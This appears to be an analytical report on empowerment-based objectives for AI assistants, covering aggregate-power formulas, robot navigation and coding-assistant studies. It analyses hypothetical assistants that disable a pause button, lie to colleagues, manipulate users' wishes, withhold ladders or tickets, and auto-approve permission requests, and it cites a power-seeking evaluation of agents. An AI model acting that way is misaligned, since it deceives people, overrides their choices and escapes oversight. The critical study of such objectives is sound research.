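Five simulated pedestrians took an average of 10.7 seconds to cross a space they shared with a leading robot that lacked the empowerment reward. With the new robot, which had the reward, they took 9.1 seconds, the same as when they couldn't see the robot. The new robot's own trip took 10.9 seconds, compared with 10.6 for the leading robot. In a separate test, 30 people each steered one pedestrian in a simulator and rated the new robot's social behaviour highest.

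Considering bystanders added only 0.3 seconds to travel time here. One likely reason is that a robot in an open space can slow down or go around people, whereas in a narrow hallway one agent has to wait for the other. But the study measured travel times, which don't show whether pedestrians could have gone elsewhere. It also kept the number of pedestrians fixed.

Designers can also use empowerment to test robots trained in some other way. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) estimates a pedestrian's empowerment with neural networks. One network predicts how the pedestrian's movement changes the space around them, and another infers the movement from the result. The more accurate the inference, the more influence the pedestrian has. In simulations, the scores differed significantly between navigation methods. A designer who uses empowerment only as a test doesn't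 have to weigh it against the robot's task during training, but must still decide how low a score is unacceptable.

### Giving the most weight to whoever has the least

Heitzig and Potham start from each person's goal-based power, I_h, the logarithm of the effective number of goals that person can attain. They combine these values into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h)

where the sum covers everyone the assistant counts. The parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) is positive and sets how strongly the assistant avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, each term is 1 divided by that person's effective number of goals. A person with one attainable goal contributes 1 to the sum, a person with two contributes 0.5, and a person with 1,024 contributes about 0.001. A lower sum means a higher P, so the assistant gains most by helping the people with the largest terms.

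If two people have 1 bit each, the terms are 0.5 and 0.5, so P = −log₂ 1 = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other rises to 10, the terms are 1 and 0.001, and P falls to −0.0014. An assistant that maximizes P would reject this change, but one that maximizes the plain sum would accept it, because the total rises from 2 bits to 10.

The table applies both scores to a user and a bystander, with ξ = 1.

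| Change in power (user, bystander) | Plain sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) to (10, 0) | 2 to 10 | 0 to −0.001 |
| (3, 1) to (5, 0) | 4 to 5 | 0.68 to −0.04 |
| (1, 3) to (3, 2) | 4 to 5 | 0.68 to 1.42 |
| (3, 1) to (2, 1.8) | 4 to 3.8 | 0.68 to 0.90 |

In the third row, the assistant takes 1 bit from the bystander, because the user starts with less. In the last row, it takes 1 bit from the user to give the bystander only 0.8. An assistant that maximizes P gives its user no priority over anyone else it counts.

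### Why the formula has this shape

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from nine conditions. Some are mild. Aggregate power must depend only on how much power people have, not on who they are, and it must rise whenever anyone's power rises. When comparing two situations, the assistant must ignore anyone whose power is the same in both. These conditions lead to a score that applies some function f to each person's power and adds up the results.

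A delay can shrink everyone's chances of attaining their goals by the same factor, so that everyone loses the same number of bits. Heitzig and Potham also require that such a uniform loss never change which of two situations ranks higher. Only three shapes of f remain: a straight line, a curve that rises ever more steeply, and −2^(−ξI), which levels off as power grows.

The straight line simply adds up people's power, and the steepening curve favours concentrating power in a few people. Heitzig and Potham exclude both with a principle from welfare economics, under which moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total, as long as the weaker one does not become the stronger. They get the same result if they instead require that some losses be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

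The logarithm outside the sum comes from requiring that, when a person acts in two unconnected parts of the world, their total power is the sum of their power over each part.

The most unusual condition is that adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged. This condition by itself excludes the straight line, because adding such a person would make the plain sum infinite. Someone who prefers the plain sum must therefore reject both this condition and the one about transfers.

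### How well is a person's last bit protected?

The conditions don't determine ξ. Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1 so that an assistant wouldn't take away a person's last choice between two options. At that value, no gain to a person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for reducing another person from 1 bit to 0. They relate this to minimal individual rights.

The protection weakens as more people benefit. The 2026 paper proves that it holds against gains to k other people, each starting with 1 bit, if

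k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, k is 1, so gains to two people can outweigh one person's loss. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, and the assistant can reduce one to 0 and raise the other two to 10. It does so, because P rises from −0.58 to −0.003. ξ must be at least 6.7 to prevent gains to 100 others from outweighing that one person's loss, and about 20 to prevent gains to a million others from doing so.

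The protection also depends on how much the others have. If one person has 1 bit and another has 0, the assistant will reduce the first to 0 in order to give the second 10 bits, because this raises P from −0.58 to about 0.

The objective gives a person's last bit of power no extra protection either. If everyone starts with equal power, large enough gains to k other people can offset any loss to one person smaller than log₂(k + 1)/ξ bits. With ξ = 1 and one other person, the limit is 1 bit, whether the loss is from 1 bit to 0 or from 5 bits to 4. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, and one of them can attain either of two goals with certainty. After losing 0.9 bits, that person might succeed only 73 percent of the time with each goal. If the other person rises to 10 bits, P still rises from 0 to 0.1.

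P also describes a single moment, and the assistant adds up a score based on P over time, so it may take away someone's last bit of power for a while if everyone gains enough later. Because P ignores who has the power, the assistant is indifferent, all else being equal, between confining the same person every day and confining two people on alternate days. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over their lifetime and then combines the lifetimes. With ξ = 2 and the other parameters at 1, that version would favour confining the two people in turn.

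### Sharing out resources

Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to divide resources equally in many cases. Suppose it has 10 units to divide between two people, and each unit gives its owner 1 bit. With ξ = 1, an equal split gives P = 4, a split of 6 and 4 gives 3.68, and giving everything to one person gives −0.001. The plain sum is 10 bits in every case, so maximizing it wouldn't favor any division over another.

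They suggest that money might work this way if people can pay others to make independent choices for them. The result also holds if each further unit adds less power than the one before, or only slightly more. It fails if a small share is nearly useless. Suppose the 10 units can buy one machine that gives its owner 5 bits, but half of them buy nothing. An equal split leaves both people with 0 bits and P = −1. Giving everything to one person raises P to −0.04, so the assistant gives one person the machine.

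Equal resources also don't always give people equal power. Suppose one person gets 1 bit of power from each unit of resources and another, perhaps because of a disability, gets only half a bit. If the assistant has 9 units to divide, it maximizes P by giving about 3.7 to the first person and 5.3 to the second. The second person gets more resources but still ends up with less power, 2.7 bits compared with 3.7.

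Heitzig and Potham also expect the assistant to be reluctant to give someone the means to harm others, because P penalizes the resulting inequality. But they warn that it might mislead people about one another. Suppose two colleagues share a tool, and each would hide it if they expected the other to. The assistant could increase both colleagues' power by convincing each that the other always puts the tool back, even if that isn't true. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the assistant when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own model of how they behave.

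### Who counts, and for how much?

Both objectives need a list of people, and changing the list changes the score. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so that P is 0, and one of them dies. If the assistant keeps that person on the list with 0 bits, P falls to −0.58. If it removes them, P rises to 1. P always rises when someone leaves the list, so an assistant that could influence the list would have a reason to shorten it. With the plain sum, it would have a reason to add anyone with more than 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach may face problems about population and who counts as human.

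The assistant also needs to know what each person can do. A pedestrian can walk in any direction, which is easy to model, but a colleague in an office might be able to do many things the assistant doesn't know about. Yang and colleagues think it may be unrealistic for the assistant to know every bystander's possible actions.

If the assistant doesn't know everything a bystander can do, the effect depends on the objective. Empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so a bystander with only two known actions adds at most 1 bit per decision to the plain sum. With P, the missing actions can make the bystander look weak, so the assistant gives extra weight to the abilities it does know about. Under both objectives, it gives no weight to the abilities it has missed.

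Heitzig and Potham's measure requires a set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. They think general statistics about human goals could replace information about each individual. But the way a designer divides up goals can change how much weight each person gets. If the designer counts every desk a bystander might sit at as a separate goal but the whole kitchen as one goal for the user, the bystander will look more powerful and receive less protection. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state as a possible goal instead. This removes the need for a separate list of goals, but the result then depends on how the designer divides the world into states.

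Someone must also decide how much the bystander matters compared with the user. Yang and colleagues used equal weights and note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. Heitzig and Potham's formula treats everyone alike, but the designer still chooses ξ. People affected by the assistant might disagree about that choice, and those who never agreed to use the assistant may have no say in it.

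An assistant could still serve one particular user if other people's power were a limit on its actions instead of part of its goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant could pursue its user's aims but take only actions that it doesn't expect to reduce long-term aggregate power below its present level. This would stop the assistant from taking power from the user merely to raise the total. But because the limit applies to the aggregate, the assistant could still take options from one bystander if others gained enough.

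### The assistant's own reach

Neither J_U + J_B nor P has a term for what the assistant can do. If the user and the bystander each go from 1 bit to 2 while the assistant goes from 3 to 10, both objectives count only the people's gains. Heitzig and Potham list growing inequality between people and AI systems among the possible effects of their objective. The inequality aversion in P doesn't prevent this inequality, because the formula compares people only with one another. A designer could add a direct penalty on the assistant's power.

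Serving more people can also make the assistant harder to stop. In Heitzig and Potham's pause-button example, an assistant that raised one user's attainable goals from 90 to 100 left the button working if it expected to be paused for no more than about one step in eleven. Suppose ten such people rely on the assistant, but only one has the button. With ξ = 1 and the same formulas, a working button still adds one goal for one person, but each pause now takes goals from all ten. The assistant therefore disables the button unless it expects to be paused for less than about one step in 112.

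## Could the assistant restrict the very person it serves?

An assistant can restrict its user even when no one else is present. Many of the things people want most, such as a child or a settled home, leave them with fewer options, so an assistant rewarded for increasing the user's options has a reason to prevent them. Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that this conflict largely disappears over a long enough horizon. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure avoids some forms of it, but their assistant would still omit some options when offering the user choices, delay irreversible requests and perhaps mislead the user. The most effective fixes need information about what the user wants, which designers had hoped to do without.

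### Choices that use up other choices

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family deciding whether to have a child. With a child, they can travel to far fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that stops families from having children. Myers and colleagues say this kind of conflict is perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment.

The Lunar Lander assistant that hovered when players wanted to land had the same incentive, because a craft loses options as it nears the ground. Options are worth having partly because people can take them, but taking one often uses up others, and the score counts only the options that remain.

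Blocking a choice also removes an option, but the score penalizes this only slightly. Suppose a family could bring about any of 64 outcomes, which is 6 bits. One of them is having a child, after which 16 outcomes remain, or 4 bits. If the assistant makes having a child impossible, the family still has 63 outcomes, or 5.98 bits. It loses 0.02 bits per step and avoids a possible permanent loss of 2 bits per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, blocking scores higher if the chance that the family will have a child is more than about 0.06 percent per step. The assistant can make this comparison by predicting what the family will do, without knowing what they want.

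The result depends on what the designer counts. Children also make things possible, such as teaching someone to swim or having grandchildren. If the description of the state included enough of these, the family's score would rise, and the assistant would have a reason to push reluctant couples into parenthood.

Counting the child as a person makes the conflict worse under Heitzig and Potham's formula for aggregate power, P. P rises when someone leaves the list of people, and it falls when a child is born unless other people gain power. With ξ = 1, two parents with 3 bits each give P = 2. A newborn with 0 bits lowers P to −0.32. Once the child has grown up and also has 3 bits, P is 1.42, still lower than before the birth.

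### Cannell's case for empowering people

Cannell observes that health, wealth, knowledge and influence help with almost any long-term goal, so good plans for very different goals begin in much the same way and diverge only later. An assistant that improves a person's position therefore serves that person's goal, whatever it is. Cannell concludes that safe AI "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values". He adds that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change over time, so building a mistaken version of them into a machine could be disastrous.

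Whether someone should save depends on their horizon. Suppose they can spend their money now and get 1 unit of enjoyment at every step, or invest it for 20 steps and then get 3 units at every step. Investing is better if γ²⁰ is greater than 1/3, which means the discount factor γ must be above about 0.947. A person this patient should invest whether they like opera or fishing, so an assistant can help them without knowing which they like.

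But if another 20 steps would triple the return again, the same comparison still favours waiting. Someone who always followed it would keep saving and never go to the opera. When to stop saving depends on how long the person expects to live and what they want the money for, and the argument from long horizons leaves out both.

Cannell also argues that at least one of four claims must be true:

- power is not useful for most goals in realistic environments;
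- approximations of empowerment are not useful for motivating advanced AI;
- advanced AI will not learn models of itself and others;
- an altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximizes.

Cannell finds the first three hard to believe and so accepts the last, but all four could be false. An AI might understand people well and find power useful, yet have a final goal other than anyone's empowerment, such as making people happy. Even if an altruistic AI and a selfish one had nearly the same design, that wouldn't show that maximizing someone's empowerment is good for them. Cannell describes the altruistic AI as following a golden rule, treating a person as they would want to be treated if they were selfish or planned far enough ahead, but many people aren't selfish and don't plan that far ahead.

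In a reply to the forum post *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"*, one writer defends Cannell's argument but accepts that empowerment matches a person's goals perfectly only as the discount factor approaches 1. The writer lists three open problems: people care about others, they discount the future, and it isn't clear how to combine the empowerment of many people. Discounting seems the least serious to the writer, because an AI could learn people's short-term wishes by ordinary methods and use empowerment only for the long term.

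That division would let someone spend money on an expensive dinner. It doesn't help the family, because having a child is a long-term goal that still closes off options.

### Changing the person instead

The same forum post sums up two worries from the discussion of Cannell's essay. An AI might paralyse people to preserve their potential to act, or it might forbid ways of life that limit them, such as retreating to the mountains. Both worries reflect the fear that it would "erase all practical differences between you and the maximally longtermist version of you".

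Cannell accepts in his essay that maximizing only empowerment might eventually strip away some, though not most, human values. He expects an AI to preserve a person's identity, because it has to identify that person in the future to calculate their future empowerment. How much this protects the person depends on how the AI tests for identity. If it recognizes someone by their memories, for instance, it could change their ambitions and still count them as the same person.

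The forum post instead proposes maximizing the diversity of states across the universe's whole past and future. That might protect the hermit in the mountains, since hermits add variety. But the objective could also reward sending someone to the mountains against their will, because it measures variety rather than control. Entropic choice has the same weakness when it counts a wind that blows the user around as freedom.

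An assistant could also leave every option open and change what the person wants. If it talks the couple out of having a child, all 64 outcomes remain possible, but the couple no longer tries to have one, which would reduce their options by 2 bits. Persuasion doesn't lower the assistant's score, whereas blocking the choice lowered it by 0.02 bits per step.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that nobody has found a principled line between good counsel and manipulation. People usually call an act manipulated when it traces to someone else's free will instead of the actor's own. Byrnes thinks this relies on imagining a will that has no causes. The better an AI could predict people, the less use it would have for that idea, so a rule against manipulation might stop constraining it.

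Byrnes also thinks Cannell dismisses the problem too quickly. Cannell discusses difficulties that arise because agents are part of the physical world, and replies that any powerful AI will have to solve them for itself. Byrnes doubts that the AI's solution would carry over to people. An AI that wants paperclips can resist manipulation just by protecting that goal, but people are still working out what they want. Cannell's passage is also mainly about other difficulties. For example, some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions in cryptocurrency, so a naive measure of empowerment would count that money as already theirs. Solving that problem wouldn't settle how far an AI may go in persuading someone.

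One remedy, which Byrnes credits to Max Harms, is to penalize the AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what someone wants, so the penalty would discourage the AI from sharing such facts. Another remedy is to make the AI indifferent to what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes rejects this because an AI can't explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands, and what people believe affects what they want.

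Some readers who replied to Byrnes are more hopeful. One points out that deception, at least, can be defined without referring to free will. One party deceives another by passing on falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give the other false beliefs, which the other then acts on. Another reader would have people tell the AI not to manipulate them, by their own standards of manipulation, and to report borderline cases. This instruction would catch an assistant that lied to the couple, but it is less clear that it would catch one that kept raising true facts about the cost of childcare, if the couple came to see this as good advice.

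### A shorter menu

Unlike ordinary empowerment, Heitzig and Potham's measure takes people's mistakes into account. As a result, their assistant limits how many options it offers.

Suppose the user picks one of k items, each leading to a different outcome. The user tends to pick the one they want, with a reliability of β. (This β describes the user, not the assistant.) The chance of picking the right item is

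e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

A longer menu puts more goals within reach but makes each one harder to attain. Goal-based power is highest when

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where ζ is the extra weight on goals the user can attain reliably. With ζ = 2 and β = 3, the best menu has about 19 items.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the wanted item | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
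| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

An assistant that maximized ordinary empowerment would offer all 100 items, for 6.64 bits of empowerment. Heitzig and Potham present the shorter menu of 19 items as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but the user still picks the wrong item nearly half the time. A higher ζ would make the assistant more careful. With ζ = 10, it would offer only two items, and the user would pick correctly 95 percent of the time.

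The formula also determines how many items to offer, but not which ones. If the user is equally likely to want any of the 100 items, a 19-item menu has a 19 percent chance of including the one they want. Overall, the user has about a 10 percent chance of getting that item from the shorter menu, compared with 17 percent from the full menu. The assistant therefore raises the user's measured power while making them less likely to get what they want, because the measure gives extra weight to reliable choices even when that means leaving some goals out entirely.

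### Asking before obeying

The assistant sometimes asks for confirmation, in case the user gave an order by mistake. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the user wants the assistant to do either A or B, but names the wrong one 10 percent of the time when asked. The assistant decides in advance how many times the user must give the same answer. If the answers differ, the assistant starts over. Each answer takes one step, and the user's discount factor is 0.99.

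| Matching answers required | User's ability to attain the goal | Chance the assistant does the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.1% |

Under the best policy, the assistant obeys an order after the user confirms it once. A second confirmation would prevent a few more mistakes, but the delay would outweigh that benefit. If the user were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, the assistant would obey the first order without asking for confirmation. Asking again is also less useful when the user makes mistakes very frequently, because they will often fail to confirm an order they meant.

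The assistant has another reason to ask before carrying out an irreversible order, because the user can still change their mind while it waits. Heitzig and Potham argue that it will eventually obey, since otherwise the user couldn't attain the goal at all. That rules out endless refusal but not a long delay, and for a couple who want a child, a few years of delay could amount to a refusal. Heitzig and Potham's calculation assumes an assistant that cares only about the user's power at that moment, so it leaves out any benefit from keeping the decision open. An assistant that valued future power might ask more often than the risk of a mistake justifies.

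### Protection and useful falsehoods

Heitzig and Potham also expect the assistant to withhold the means of self-harm unless it believes the user most probably won't use them that way. This is a hypothesis they don't formally analyze. But their reward for a single user, −1 divided by the effective number of attainable goals, suggests how cautious the assistant might be.

A user might be able to attain 10 goals without a ladder and 11 with one, but a bad fall would permanently reduce that number to 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the assistant refuses to hand over the ladder if the chance of such a fall is more than about 0.02 percent per step. Most people would accept a small risk to fix their own roof, but the score doesn't account for that preference.

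The score also doesn't distinguish harm from commitment. Someone who takes a train to join a monastery may likewise go from 11 attainable goals to 2. If the assistant controlled the tickets, it would withhold that person's ticket for the same reason it would withhold the ladder, even if the person had wanted a monastic life for years.

The assistant may also give people false beliefs about each other, as when it persuades colleagues to put a shared tool back. Heitzig and Potham expect this mainly where people who understood each other correctly would not keep to the arrangement that gives them the most power. If each colleague hides the tool only because they expect the other to, an honest assistant could tell them both that cooperation will work if they trust each other.

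If each colleague would rather hide the tool whatever the other does, telling them the truth may not stop them. The assistant could then falsely tell each one that the other checks the shelf every evening and will retaliate if the tool is missing. If the lie lets each attain four goals instead of two, each gains one bit of power. The measure counts that gain in full, although both people would presumably object to being deceived.

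Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for mistaken beliefs about other people. It would discourage this lie, but not a lie about the ladder, such as telling the user it is broken. They also warn that training could give the assistant a convenient but wrong model of people, and the penalty might then fall on true beliefs.

### What different repairs would change

Myers and colleagues' effective empowerment ignores options a person never uses, so it doesn't fall when distant holidays become impossible for a couple who never travel. But predictable choices add nothing to it either. The decision whether to try for a child adds 0 bits if the couple are certain to try and 1 bit if they are equally likely to decide either way, so the assistant has a reason to keep them undecided. The assistant also has little data to learn from when people make a choice only once or twice in their lives.

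Soft maximization makes obstruction less certain without modelling anyone's wishes. Using the rule from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, suppose blocking a choice has a Q value of −1 and allowing it has −1.5. With β = 5, the assistant blocks the choice 88 percent of the time, so a persistent user would get through after about nine attempts on average. With β = 1, it blocks the choice 60 percent of the time, but it would also choose the worse of two ordinary actions with the same two Q values 40 percent of the time. Lowering β reduces the assistant's help along with its mistakes, because β doesn't distinguish between them.

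Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum over possible goals with an average weighted by how likely people are to hold each goal, which would give the assistant that kind of information. If 19 of the 100 items on the menu account for 95 percent of what people want, a menu of only those 19 gives the user a 50 percent chance of getting the right one, compared with 17 percent from the full list. However, someone with an unusual wish might never see it on the menu.

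General statistics may not be enough for the family either. Suppose 30 percent of similar families most want a child, 70 percent most want to travel, and each choice rules out the other. An assistant that uses these percentages to weight what the family can still attain scores 0.3 if they have a child and 0.7 if it prevents them from having one. It would favor their having a child only if it knew that this particular family was, say, 90 percent likely to want one, and to learn that it would have to infer their goal.

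Heitzig and Potham describe an approach between pure empowerment and pure goal inference, in which the assistant starts out ignorant of people's goals and updates its estimates as it observes them. Designers could choose any point between the two by adjusting how quickly the assistant learns and forgets. If they always spread a fifth of the weight evenly over ten goals, each goal would keep a weight of at least 2 percent. The assistant would then have a weak reason to keep a goal attainable even if it had wrongly ruled that goal out.

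It also brings back the problems of inferring goals, including the need for an accurate model of how behaviour reveals them. If the weights can change, the assistant may also gain by changing them. Suppose the couple could have a child only through a treatment that works half the time, but could certainly get a dog. With ζ = 2, the wish for a child contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the score, and a wish for a dog would contribute 1. An assistant that expects to use the couple's future wishes as weights can quadruple its score by persuading them to want a dog instead. If it kept using the wishes they have now, it would keep working towards a child even after they changed their minds.

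## What happens when the assistant is a language model?

In grids and video games, a program can simulate a user's next moves or learn from many recorded ones. Nobody can list everything a person might write next, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one), so it can estimate how predictable the person is.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used those probabilities to train a coding assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the rest to the user. Programmers preferred it to an untrained assistant. The trained assistant could only suggest text, so the tests don't show whether it would try to extend its own reach. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how much influence such agents have, and found that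 this influence rose sharply when an agent entered a working password. No published study appears to have applied that measurement to an assistant trained to empower a user.

### Finish what is obvious, then stop

The method, which Ellis and colleagues call Empower, turns finished programs into training examples in four steps:

1. Cut a program at a random point and treat the text before the cut as what the user has written so far.
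2. Use a language model to calculate how likely the program's actual next tokens were, given only that text.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that continuation and then stop.

A number η (the Greek letter eta) sets the threshold. The rule in step 3 is

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

which means that P must be greater than 2^(−η). In the simulations η was 0.32, for a threshold of 80 percent. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The first four together have a probability of 0.83, and the fifth lowers it to 0.50, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and stop. Long continuations fail even when every token is nearly certain. If each is 99 percent likely, the assistant learns to stop after 22.

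Ellis and colleagues did not give the programming problem to the model that calculates the probabilities. Someone who knows the problem could predict much more of the solution, just as an observer who knows a person's errand can predict which exit they will take. Without the problem, the assistant treats only generic code as obvious.

The training data came from 4,138 problems on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Each problem had one attempted solution, which might be wrong. The method treats these programs as the user's writing, but no person wrote them. In the main experiments, Google's language model Gemma-3-27B-it wrote them. The researchers trained three smaller models as assistants (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) without collecting user ratings.

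### The link to empowerment

Empower never calculates which states the user can reach. Ellis and colleagues connect it to effective empowerment with an inequality. Let X be the next token the user would write and F the text that follows later. The user's influence at that moment is

I(X; F) = H(X) − H(X | F) ≤ H(X)

If X is easy to predict, H(X) is small, so the user can't gain much influence by writing it themselves. If the assistant writes it, the user gets sooner to a point where their choice matters.

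This argument holds only if the language model predicts what users write about as well as the true probabilities would. It also replaces H(X), an average over everything the user might write, with the value for the one continuation in the data. Ellis and colleagues call this a rough approximation that works well in practice.

The inequality holds in only one direction, since a token that is hard to predict may still make little difference. In a text editor, the later text usually still contains the token, so H(X | F) is nearly zero and the two sides are nearly equal. But then a choice between two equally likely variable names counts as 1 bit, the same as a choice between two equally likely algorithms.

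The calculation also ends with the next token. The earlier method for grids and Overcooked rewarded the assistant for the influence a user had many steps later, whereas Empower relies on the assumption that skipping predictable text leads to more influence. But a predictable line can also close off choices, as when importing a popular library may commit the user to that library's way of doing things.

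### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants on 554 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. A larger language model played the user. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to 10 tokens of its own. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed every test. The column for other training gives the best result from assistants trained on continuations of a fixed or random length.

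| Simulated user | Assistant | Empower | Other training | Untrained | Untrained, 10-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 19.8 |
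| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 16.5 | 16.1 | 17.4 |

Empower came first in every row, though its lead over the 10-token limit in the fifth row is within the margin of error. It also came first on a score that gives a correct program less credit the more tokens the user had to read or write.

The abstract of the 2025 version reports an average gain of 192 percent over an assistant with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's tables support a smaller average gain over training on 20-token continuations, 117 percent with Gemma as the user and 98 percent with Llama. The abstract of the 2026 conference version leaves out the 192 percent figure.

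Two features of the test make the results harder to interpret. The simulated user was the same model that had written the training programs, so each assistant had learned from its own user's writing. Also, no comparison included a user working alone, so the results show that Empower was better than the other assistants, but not how much the simulated user gained from having an assistant.

### Eighteen programmers

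Eighteen people then tried two assistants based on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained with Empower and the other untrained but limited to 20 tokens. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, one of which was to simulate a player who walks across a grid with lava in it. They worked alone for 25 minutes and then with each assistant for 15 minutes. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

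Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance. The recorded keystrokes show that the assistants behaved differently.

| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
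| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21 for the other assistant. They also deleted less per accepted suggestion from Empower, but that may only be because its suggestions were shorter. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22 percent of the text they accepted from Empower and 16 percent of the text they accepted from the other assistant. The clearest finding is that people liked an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less at a time. Ellis and colleagues didn't report whether Empower helped anyone finish the problem.

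This assistant also used a much looser threshold than the one in the simulations, because people in a pilot study preferred it. With η = 4, a continuation needs a probability of only 6.25 percent. Each choice between two equally likely continuations uses up 1 bit, so the training text stops before the first such choice at η = 0.32 but can run through three at η = 4. The version people preferred had therefore learned to make some open decisions for them.

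### Does stopping limit the assistant's own reach?

Empower limits how much the assistant writes before the user takes over, but it doesn't limit what the assistant can do. In these tests the editor set that limit, because the assistant could only suggest text and the user could always reject it.

Training also gave the assistant no reason to seek more reach. It learned to reproduce stored text, and nothing that happened afterward affected its reward, so gaining a tool or staying in operation couldn't raise its score. An assistant that plans ahead to increase the user's influence has such a reason. This difference comes from training by imitation and would disappear if a designer used the same measure as a reward over many steps.

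In their ethics statement, Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeking agent. They write that their own methods avoid this risk by focusing on collaboration with people. That is a reasonable answer to the concern about rewarding an assistant directly for empowering itself, but it doesn't cover reach that an assistant gains in order to serve its user.

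They also suggest extending the method to agents, which could automatically take actions that the user would predictably have taken. But predictable actions can give away a lot of control. If a user approves 99 of every 100 requests for wider permissions, an approval carries only 0.01 bits, so an assistant trained this way would learn to click "approve" by itself. It would also approve the one request the user would have refused, unless it could recognize it.

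The user's habits may also change. Someone who usually accepts suggestions becomes easier to predict, and if designers retrain the assistant on that person's newer work, it will learn to write more of that work. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a related process, in which an assistant that only gives advice gains influence as the user comes to rely on it. If the reward is the user's approval in each round, an assistant that gives enough weight to later rounds earns the most by encouraging that reliance. In one worked example, it never does so in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Empower doesn't train on approval, which removes that particular incentive.

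To test for power-seeking, researchers have to give an agent something to gain. *SysAdmin* (2026) did this with language models that had access to computer systems and a series of administration tasks. A second language model judged that they sought power in 1.82 percent of tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of the 51 cases it had flagged. We can't draw conclusions about Empower from these results, because the agents weren't trained on a user's empowerment, but the test does show that the missing experiment is practical.

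### Measuring an agent's influence through text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner wanted to judge how capable an agent is without listing goals for it. Their estimator, EELMA, calculates effective empowerment from a record of what the agent read and did. Like ESR, it compares two predictions of later observations, one made with knowledge of the agent's current action and one made without it.

Text can describe the same state in many ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing, but a program that counts distinct sentences would treat them as two states. EELMA first uses a language model to convert each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.

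Song and colleagues checked the estimates in a small grid and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could calculate the true values. The rankings of states by estimate and by true value agreed closely. Varied wording had little effect on accuracy in the grid. But in one comparison in the appendix, using the puzzle, the average estimate dropped from 0.22 bits to 0.03 with varied wording, when the true value was 0.30.

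They then tested agents on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites, and τ-bench, where agents handle customer service requests with software tools. On three of the four kinds of website, models with more empowerment also earned more reward. The fourth, a shop, showed no such relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended on reasoning about prices. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.39 for the pooled WebArena results and 0.71 for τ-bench.

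Simple measures of variety did worse. In τ-bench, the entropy of the states an agent visited correlated at −0.71 with its reward, because the weaker models tried a wider variety of things. This supports the earlier objection that entropic choice counts variety whether or not anyone controls it.

Empowerment had a similar problem among the weakest agents. On τ-bench's retail tasks, where no model passed more than 7 percent, smaller models invented invalid commands and got back many different error messages. Each error was predictable from its command, so the estimate counted these errors as influence.

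### Passwords and open doors

The most useful experiment for this report's question used a shop's administration pages. Song and colleagues turned off automatic log-in, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. Logging in earned no reward by itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step.

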